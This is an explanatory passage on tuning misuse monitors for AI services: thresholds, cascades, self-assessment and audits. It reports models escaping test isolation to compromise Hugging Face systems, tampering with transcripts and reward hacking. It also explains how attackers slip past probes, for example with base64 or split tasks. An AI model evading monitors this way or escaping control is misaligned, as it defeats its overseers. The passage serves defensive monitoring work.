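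When following up on an alarm takes few resources, careful sorting can be almost unnecessary. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) simulated alarms at an oilfield and compared policies for deciding which to escalate as possible attacks. With a penalty of 2 for a needless escalation and 60 for a missed attack, escalating every alarm had an expected penalty of 0.65, compared with 0.61 for the study's best policy, which waited up to six hours before deciding.

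A shortage of reviewers can change which probe is the better choice. Suppose 80% of attacks are novel, but reviewers can read only 500 flags, picked at random. They would find about 24 attacks if the flags came from probe A and about 8 if they came from probe B, even though B flags more attacks in total. Reading the highest-scoring flags first would help, but that amounts to raising the threshold again.

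The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the system does after a flag. According to the trade publication SC Media, OpenAI may block the output, send the prompt to a safer or less capable model, or escalate the case for enforcement. Suppose a missed attack does 1,000 units of harm, switching a harmless user to a weaker model does 1, and wrongly closing an account does 100. If either response would prevent the harm from an attack, switching models is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 0.1%, and closing the account is worthwhile when it is above 9%. An operator can therefore set a different threshold for each response using the same probe, provided it has measured what share of flags in each score range are real attacks.

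Automatic blocking makes false alarms worse, which favours precision, but it also gives attackers feedback, which tends to raise *a*. Silently flagging the exchange for later review avoids both problems but lets the harmful reply through.

### Biological weapons

The potential harm from biological weapons outweighs most other considerations. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic's own tests found that the model could give a would-be bioweapon maker "significant uplift". Anthropic also says that bad actors present dangerous requests as ordinary research, so an operator should expect many attacks to be novel.

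The disguise works because much ordinary research looks dangerous. Making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom. Professional standing doesn't establish that a request is harmless either. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* concerns a case where the suspects were researchers.

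When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards flagged almost all biology questions. A less capable Claude model answered the flagged questions, so a false alarm disrupted the user less than ending the conversation would have. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the safeguards as deliberately conservative and reports that, across all the topics they cover, they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average.

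In the two-probe example, a monitor that flagged 5% of a million conversations would raise about 45,000 more false alarms than probe B. If 80% of attacks are novel, it would catch at most 23 more attacks. That trade is worthwhile only if a miss does at least about 2,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is plausible for help with a biological weapon but for almost no other chatbot request.

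Two months after the launch, Anthropic rewrote its classifiers' rules for which biology content to allow. Constantin reports that this cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or lab results now get through far more often, while dual-use virology and toxicology work remains restricted. It makes sense to relax the rules for medical questions first, since a question about a blood test is very unlikely to come from someone making a weapon.

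### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks can also do severe damage, and the people behind them are skilled and persistent. But false alarms are a bigger problem than in biology, because so many people do legitimate work that looks like an attack. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* points out that the same capabilities help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities and help criminals exploit them.

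Corporate security teams have long had this problem. *The Exclusion Ratchet* cites measurements from one security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were true attacks, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 49% correctly detected the activity they were designed to detect, but that activity had a legitimate business reason. A better detector of suspicious activity would not remove those alerts, because ruling them out requires knowing who is acting and why.

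An operator can get some of that information by checking who its customers are. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, lists access control alongside monitoring as a deployment safeguard. Anthropic took this approach in June 2026, when it gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers access to Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with some safeguards lifted. If most professional defenders use a separate service, lowering the threshold for everyone else causes fewer false alarms than it would if everyone shared one service. The separate service then needs its own threat model, since a stolen account there is more useful to an attacker.

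When an operator has not checked a customer, it can reasonably accept more false alarms on that customer's security questions than on unrelated ones, as in Google DeepMind's 50/5/2 weighting. It should also decide which attackers the monitor is supposed to stop. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors that read text on harmful tasks that a user splits into innocent-looking steps and on indirect prompt injections. Monitors that judged the agent's actions had AUCs of 0.95 on the split tasks and 0.99 on the injections. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored only 0.52 on the injections, a failure that an operator worried only about malicious users might never notice.

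### Everyday policy breaches

A more precise probe is better for harassment, spam and similar breaches. Each breach does limited harm, most offenders have not studied the monitor, and the operator gets more chances to catch those who persist. A probe that catches 60% of a user's breaches has a 99% chance of catching at least one out of five, if its misses are independent.

The operator can also wait for a second flag before acting. If errors are independent, an innocent user who has 100 conversations a month monitored by a probe with a 0.1% FPR has a 9.5% chance of at least one flag that month but less than a 0.5% chance of two. Errors often aren't independent, though. A nurse who regularly asks about overdoses may set off the same false alarm every week, so repeated flags on one subject are weaker evidence than they seem.

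*When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) examines a similar decision for companies that plant decoys to catch disloyal employees. Requiring more evidence before accusing anyone reduced false detections but delayed real ones. The lower of two evidence thresholds did better in five comparisons, all of which set the harm from an attack at 100 and the harm from a false detection at 10. For minor breaches, a false detection usually does more harm than the breach, so waiting for more evidence makes sense. SC Media reports that OpenAI considers both severity and repeat behaviour when deciding on enforcement.

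### A misbehaving model

When a probe is used to detect misbehaviour by the model during training or testing, a false alarm interrupts the developer's work rather than a customer's, but a miss can be very serious. OpenAI acknowledges that during cybersecurity tests in 2026, its models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

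OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out stricter monitoring rules adopted after that incident. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token it generates and pass possible problems to slower automated investigators. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue, which is reasonable if an unnecessary pause does much less harm than a real breach.

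Speed matters here as well as recall. OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble, so an hour can pass before anyone pauses the model. In the oilfield simulation, waiting for more evidence stopped being worthwhile if an attack in progress did more than about 0.4% to 0.8% of its total damage per hour, a rate that a fast AI agent could easily exceed.

Some misbehaviour is common. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three leading open models cheated in 50% to 96% of their runs on three common tests of AI agents. (Goodfire is an interpretability company with a commercial interest in monitoring tools.) When half the runs involve cheating, a probe with 90% recall and a 1% FPR has a precision of 99%.

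Higher precision doesn't guarantee a manageable workload, though. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a study in which AI models checked the logs of other AI agents. The auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking but raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That 40% precision is far above probe A's, but OpenTools says that false alarms would overwhelm human reviewers at scale. The workload depends on the number of flags, which grows with the enormous number of logs that agents produce.

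Following up a single serious incident can be expensive too. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face incident. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR's small team relied on AI to help read them and spent roughly $400,000 on it.

A developer should therefore use different thresholds for different kinds of misbehaviour. Cheating on a test is common and usually does little immediate harm, so the developer can review a sample of the flags or handle them automatically. Breaking out of an isolated environment is rare and dangerous, so the developer should accept many more false alarms per real case.

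Severity also matters when judging missed incidents. OpenAI replayed a small set of past incidents with new safeguards and rated everything they missed as low severity. That is more reassuring than a recall figure alone, but it depends on how severity was graded. In one case rated low severity, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' machines.

### The dispute over blocking too much

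Anthropic's biology safeguards set off a public argument about how many harmless requests a company should block to stop a few dangerous ones. Constantin describes users whose sessions stopped mid-task and quotes one who joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". When safeguards block legitimate requests, someone trying to understand a symptom gets a worse answer, and a vaccine researcher loses time.

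False alarms can also make the world less safe. OpenAI argues that AI currently gives cyber defenders an advantage that may not last, and defenders who can't get help leave more weaknesses for attackers to find. Blocked users may switch to a model with weaker safeguards, where the original company can't monitor them.

The argument for blocking more is that a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm. A user who gets a weaker answer can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but the victims of a biological attack have no such remedy. A company that waits for proof that its safeguards are too loose may get that proof only when a catastrophe happens. Anthropic says its tests found that the model offered capabilities that a weapon maker "could not find anywhere else". If that is right, a miss can be harmful even though textbooks and search engines are available.

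Choosing between these arguments requires estimates of what false alarms and disasters cost. Suppose a service has a billion sessions and wrongly flags 5% of them, or 50 million. If each false alarm costs its user $1, the total is $50 million, which is worth paying to cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster by more than five percentage points. If each costs $20, the total is $1 billion, and blocking would break even only if it prevented a disaster of that size that was otherwise certain. For a pandemic that did $1 trillion of damage, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would offset even the $1 billion cost.

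People who agree on how bad the disaster would be can still disagree about how much the extra blocking reduces its probability. The critics make a good point here that blocking more requests does not always stop more attackers. Flags on questions about pregnancy or blood tests burden legitimate users and catch almost no attackers. A monitor that blocks thousands of these questions might still miss a careful attacker who disguises a request as routine vaccine work.

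Anthropic's best defence is that, by its own account, it tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model both safely and quickly. Rewriting the biology rules later took several weeks. If the alternative was to withhold the model until the classifiers improved, users with harmless biology questions lost little by the early release, and everyone else got a better model sooner. This defence weakens the longer the false alarms last, and it doesn't excuse the most obvious ones if Anthropic could have removed them before launch.

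## Combining a probe with slower monitors

False alarms do the most damage when a flag stops the reply. An operator can instead send flagged conversations to a slower, more accurate monitor, usually a language model. If the language model clears the conversation, the false alarm has only used some computation and perhaps caused a short delay. In *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, Anthropic explains that the first stage of its two-stage system, which takes little compute, can run at a higher false positive rate (FPR) because a flag no longer means a refusal.

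### Two thresholds instead of one

Engineers call such a chain of monitors a cascade. The one that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini clears prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those it scores above an upper threshold, and uses a language model to classify the rest.

The probe from the million-conversation example shows how much this can help. It catches 90% of familiar attacks at an FPR of 0.1%. If 5% of harmless conversations score above the lower threshold and 10 in a million score above the upper one, then under the same bell-curve assumption the conversations divide as follows. The last column is for attacks of a new kind, which score two standard deviations lower than familiar ones.

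| Probe score | Action | Harmless conversations | Familiar attacks, of 100 | New attacks, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Clear | 949,905 | 0.3 | 23 |
| Middle | Ask the language model | 49,985 | 45 | 74 |
| High | Flag at once | 10 | 54 | 3 |

Now suppose that the language model catches 90% of the attacks it reads and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations it reads:

| Monitor | Familiar attacks caught | New attacks caught | False alarms |
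|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone, 0.1% FPR | 90 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Probe alone, 5% FPR | nearly 100 | 77 | 50,000 |
| Cascade | 95 | 69 | 510 |

The cascade catches most of the new attacks that a very sensitive probe would catch, with about half the false alarms of the strict probe. This requires the language model to read 5% of all traffic.

The language model may wrongly flag more than the assumed 1% of the harmless conversations that reach it, because those conversations already look suspicious. If it flagged 5% of them, the cascade would raise about 2,500 false alarms. But a probe alone that raised as many false alarms would still catch only 33 of the new attacks.

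There is some evidence that language models cope with unfamiliar attacks better than specialised detectors do. In *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, asking a general language model whether a question was harmful worked much better than using the specialised products on the market. Those products sometimes caught almost nothing when an attacker used a new trick, such as writing the request in base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. This is a good argument for putting a language model second in the chain, but the first monitor may still miss a new attack and never pass it on.

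### Attacks that never reach the language model

Suppose a probe passes on 70% of novel attacks and the language model catches 90% of those. The cascade catches 63%. Even a perfect language model would raise this only to 70%, while a probe that passed on 90% of the attacks would raise it to 81%. With an upper threshold as well, the formula is

recall = (share of attacks above the upper threshold) + (share in the middle) × (language model's recall on those).

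An engineer has to measure that last figure on attacks that the probe forwards. Suppose the language model, tested alone on 100 novel attacks, catches 90, and the probe forwards 70 of them. If the probe clears all ten attacks that the language model would miss, the cascade catches 70. If it forwards all ten, the cascade catches 60. Compared with overlapping errors, independent errors therefore improve precision, because the two monitors seldom raise the same false alarm, but they also let more attacks through, because an attack only has to fool one monitor.

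An attacker can target the probe, because an attack that scores low enough on it never reaches the better monitor. The low threshold makes this harder, since the attack has to score below the top 5% of ordinary conversations instead of the top 0.1%. An attacker who has practised on a copy of the probe may still succeed.

How much this matters depends on what an unexamined input can do. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which the first check is a fixed rule that takes little compute. Codex works in a sandbox where it can edit only certain files, and a separate agent reviews any action that reaches outside. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7.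 The sandbox limits the damage that the unreviewed actions can do, but nothing similar limits the damage from a prompt that a probe has cleared.

### How well cascades have worked

For Gemini, Kramár and colleagues used a cascade, with their selected probe first and a prompted language model second. When the probe deferred to Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of inputs, the weighted error was lower than for either monitor alone. They also report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. The 8% and one-fiftieth figures probably describe different threshold settings, because sending 8% of inputs to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all, unless those inputs were unusually short.

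Adding a probe to Flash can improve on Flash alone, even though the probe is the weaker monitor overall, because the probe does better on some kinds of input. In the error table given earlier, it missed fewer long attacks than Flash and flagged fewer harmless conversations about security, while Flash missed far fewer of the red-team stories. A cascade can use the probe's clearest results and send the doubtful cases to Flash. The error bars are wide, though, so the cost saving is much better established than the accuracy gain. Kramár and colleagues also say that their techniques do little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

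Anthropic had studied the same idea in 2025. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to detect requests for help with biological weapons. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. The researchers trained linear probes and other classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, and tested them on requests disguised in new ways and on prompts from earlier red-teaming.

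They then tried each classifier as the first stage of a cascade. The second stage was always a classifier as large as the monitored model itself, which would double the cost if it read everything. They calculated the cost of a cascade as

total cost = cost of the first stage + f × cost of the second stage,

where f is the share of harmless inputs that the first stage passes on. (Harmful inputs are too rare to affect the bill.) The real costs are confidential, so the study gives illustrative ones. These imply the following limits on f, with all costs as a percentage of running the monitored model:

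| First stage | Its own cost | Largest f for a total cost of 5% | Largest f for a total cost of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | 4.9% | 9.9% |
| Probe read after an added question | 3% | 2% | 7% |
| Monitored model's last layer, retrained | 4.25% | 0.75% | 5.75% |
| Separate medium-sized classifier | 9% | none | 1% |

Used alone, the retrained last layer clearly outperformed the moving-average probe, and it was generally the better first stage too. But the probe was the better first stage when total compute had to stay below 5%, because it leaves nearly the whole budget for the second stage, which can then process more than six times as many inputs. With either one first, the cascade performed about as well as the large classifier alone and used less than a tenth of the compute.

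At some settings the cascade did slightly better than the large classifier alone. The researchers think this is because the two stages make different mistakes, so the first stage screens out many more harmless inputs that the large classifier would wrongly flag than real attacks. They warn that this gain may not hold against real attackers, who can look for prompts that reliably get past the first stage. The study used prompts from red-teamers who had attacked other models and knew nothing about these classifiers, so it can't establish how robust the cascade is.

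*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) provides better evidence on that point. It describes a bounty test of Anthropic's later system in which skilled people attacked the complete cascade and found only one serious weakness.

### Longer chains

A cascade can have more than two stages, so that more suspicious activity gets more scrutiny. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that monitor the company's own use of its models. Activation probes form layer 0, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, after which people respond.

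Such a chain is affordable because the more expensive layers receive fewer items. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer passes on 5% of what it receives and costs 20 times as much per item as the layer before. The fourth layer then costs 8,000 times as much per item as the probes but receives only one item in 8,000, so every layer has the same total cost.

Recall falls with each layer, however. If each of four layers wrongly dismisses 5% of the real incidents it sees, the chain catches 81% of them. A later layer can also be wrong where the probe was right. Goodfire reports that its probes for reward hacking caught cases missed by language models that read the agent's written reasoning. It also reports that models tried to tamper with their own transcripts during the Hugging Face incident. A reviewer that reads only text might well overrule a correct flag in such a case.

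An upper threshold helps here because the probe's strongest flags then take effect without the reviewer's agreement. An engineer can also combine the probe's score with the reviewer's verdict, as Cunningham and colleagues suggested in their 2025 study of classifiers that use less compute.

The monitors that use the most compute aren't fully reliable either. According to Hall and Thompson, the METR team that investigated the Hugging Face incident still had some doubt at the end about whether it could trust its AI readers' reports. A person still has to make the final check of the evidence for any serious finding.

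### Letting the model assess its own conversation

Anthropic has since introduced a monitor that needs nearly as little compute as a probe but produces a written assessment (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the user's request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

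This takes little extra computation because the model reuses results it has already stored, as with David and Fomin's suffixes. A Chinese news report on the system, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), reports under 2% extra computation. Users don't see the assessment, and it doesn't enter the rest of the conversation.

At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes. If that classifier catches 90% of real misuse, and self-assessment catches none of the rest, then self-assessment catches about 70% of real misuse. Some apparent false alarms may also be misuse that the stronger classifier missed. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale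 misuse that other methods had not identified.

The method's results on unfamiliar harms are more impressive than those of most probes. According to 凤凰网, when all examples of either cyberattacks or fraud were removed from the training data, recall on the missing category hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. But the method depends heavily on the model's ability. In a test of four model sizes, recall at 1% FPR was about 16% for the smallest and 96% for the largest, so an operator of a small model may do better with a probe.

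A model that fails to refuse a harmful request can still recognise the problem when asked. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that models often answer questions they correctly identify as harmful, up to 30% of the time for Claude 3.7 and more than half the time for Mistral Large.

Self-assessment is much less useful for blocking attacks as they happen. 凤凰网 reports that using it this way cut attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, since each block gives them feedback. Anthropic instead runs self-assessment silently and groups the flags by organisation every night. Accounts with several high-priority flags in a day go to the safety team.

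Grouping flags by account makes a 1% false positive rate tolerable. In a million harmless conversations, that rate produces 10,000 false alarms, far too many for people to read. But at 78% recall, an account with 50 harmful conversations in a day would get about 39 flags, while a harmless account of the same size would get about one every two days. In one review, this method traced more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse to a single customer.

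Some misuse shows up only across many conversations. A click farm, for example, may send thousands of requests that each look innocent, so a probe that scores them one at a time will miss it. Anthropic also uses a slower method that summarises conversations and then summarises the summaries. Its instructions describe the known harms but also cover anything else that is overtly harmful, so it may find misuse that nobody had anticipated.

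### Random audits of what the probe clears

To estimate how many attacks a probe has cleared, an operator can pick cleared conversations at random and have the best available monitor, or a person, read them. If the probe clears N conversations and the audit finds k attacks in a random sample of n, the estimated number of missed attacks is N × k / n.

The sample has to be large because missed attacks are rare. In the cascade above, the probe cleared about 950,000 conversations, including 23 of the new attacks. A random 5% sample, about 47,500 conversations, would contain 1.2 missed attacks on average and none 31% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the operator would need to sample about 116,000 conversations, or 12%.

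If the service handles a million conversations a day, a steady 5% audit gives a useful estimate within weeks. After 30 days it would have found about 35 missed attacks, for an estimated total of 700 that month, with a 95% range of roughly 490 to 970. The audit nearly doubles the language model's workload, since the model already reads the 5% of traffic in the middle band.

The auditor's errors also affect the estimate. A language model auditor with a 1% FPR would flag about 475 harmless conversations in each day's sample, along with the one real attack, so someone has to check its flags before counting them. If it catches only 90% of the attacks in the sample, the operator should divide the estimate by 0.9. The count will omit any attack that both the probe and the auditor miss, which is a good reason to have people read a small part of the sample without seeing the output of either.

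An operator can find more missed attacks for the same effort by sampling most heavily just below the lower threshold. Under the bell-curve assumption, 14 of the 23 missed attacks are among the 100,000 highest-scoring cleared conversations. Reading 40,000 of those and 7,500 of the remaining 850,000 would turn up about 5.8 missed attacks a day instead of 1.2. To keep the estimate unbiased, the operator has to weight each find by the number of conversations it represents, which is 2.5 in the heavily sampled group and about 113 in the other. The operator still has to sample the lower-scoring group because the attacks that evade the probe most completely have the lowest scores.

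Random sampling doesn't work for extremely rare events. In September 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, and found four (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). A random 5% sample would have had an 81% chance of missing all four. When every case matters, the operator has to search all the transcripts, and it helps to know roughly what to search for.

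The sample should also come from all traffic, including any that the monitor is not supposed to cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges. An audit that sampled only conversations scored by a classifier would have missed all of them.

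### When to retrain or move a threshold

An operator should decide in advance what audit result would prompt a change, because a bad month is easy to explain away afterward. If the system's design allows for 5 missed attacks per million conversations, a 5% audit of 30 million conversations should find about 7.5. It would find 15 or more by chance only about 1% of the time, so 15 is a sensible trigger. If the real rate has risen to 23 per million, the audit will almost certainly reach 15 before the month ends.

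For severe harms, one confirmed miss should be enough to start an investigation. The operator can search the whole log for similar conversations, since one missed attack often means someone has found a method that works.

Some warning signs are visible without labeled data. If the share of traffic in the middle band climbs from 5% to 8%, something about the inputs has changed, perhaps because a new group of customers has arrived. If the language model clears nearly all the extra conversations, the probe is probably misjudging a new kind of harmless input.

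The scores of the missed attacks can help an engineer choose a repair. If most are just below the lower threshold, the quickest fix is to lower it. In the running example, passing on 15% of harmless conversations instead of 5% would send 14 more of the 23 attacks to the language model, which would catch about 13 of them but have to read three times as much. If the missed attacks' scores are scattered among those of ordinary harmless conversations, a threshold low enough to include them would send the language model too much to read, so the probe needs new training data. McKenzie and colleagues found that a few dozen examples of a new kind of input can make a noticeable difference, provided that the engineer also adds similar harmless examples.

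If the probe passed an attack on to the language model and the language model dismissed it, retraining the probe won't help. The operator should change the language model's instructions, replace the model, or lower the upper threshold so that the probe flags more conversations without review. Before lowering the threshold, the operator should check a sample of the conversations already flagged this way for false alarms, since no later step corrects them.

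A retrained probe may put its scores on a different scale, so both thresholds need to be set again. The audited conversations help with this because they are a labelled sample of the operator's own traffic. They come only from traffic that the old probe cleared, so the operator should add samples from the middle and upper bands, weighted in the same way as the audit. Audits must continue after the repair, because the new thresholds may also become wrong over time. In its safeguards report for an earlier generation of models, Anthropic acknowledges that the overall effectiveness of its defences may shift as attackers and defenders adapt to each other.
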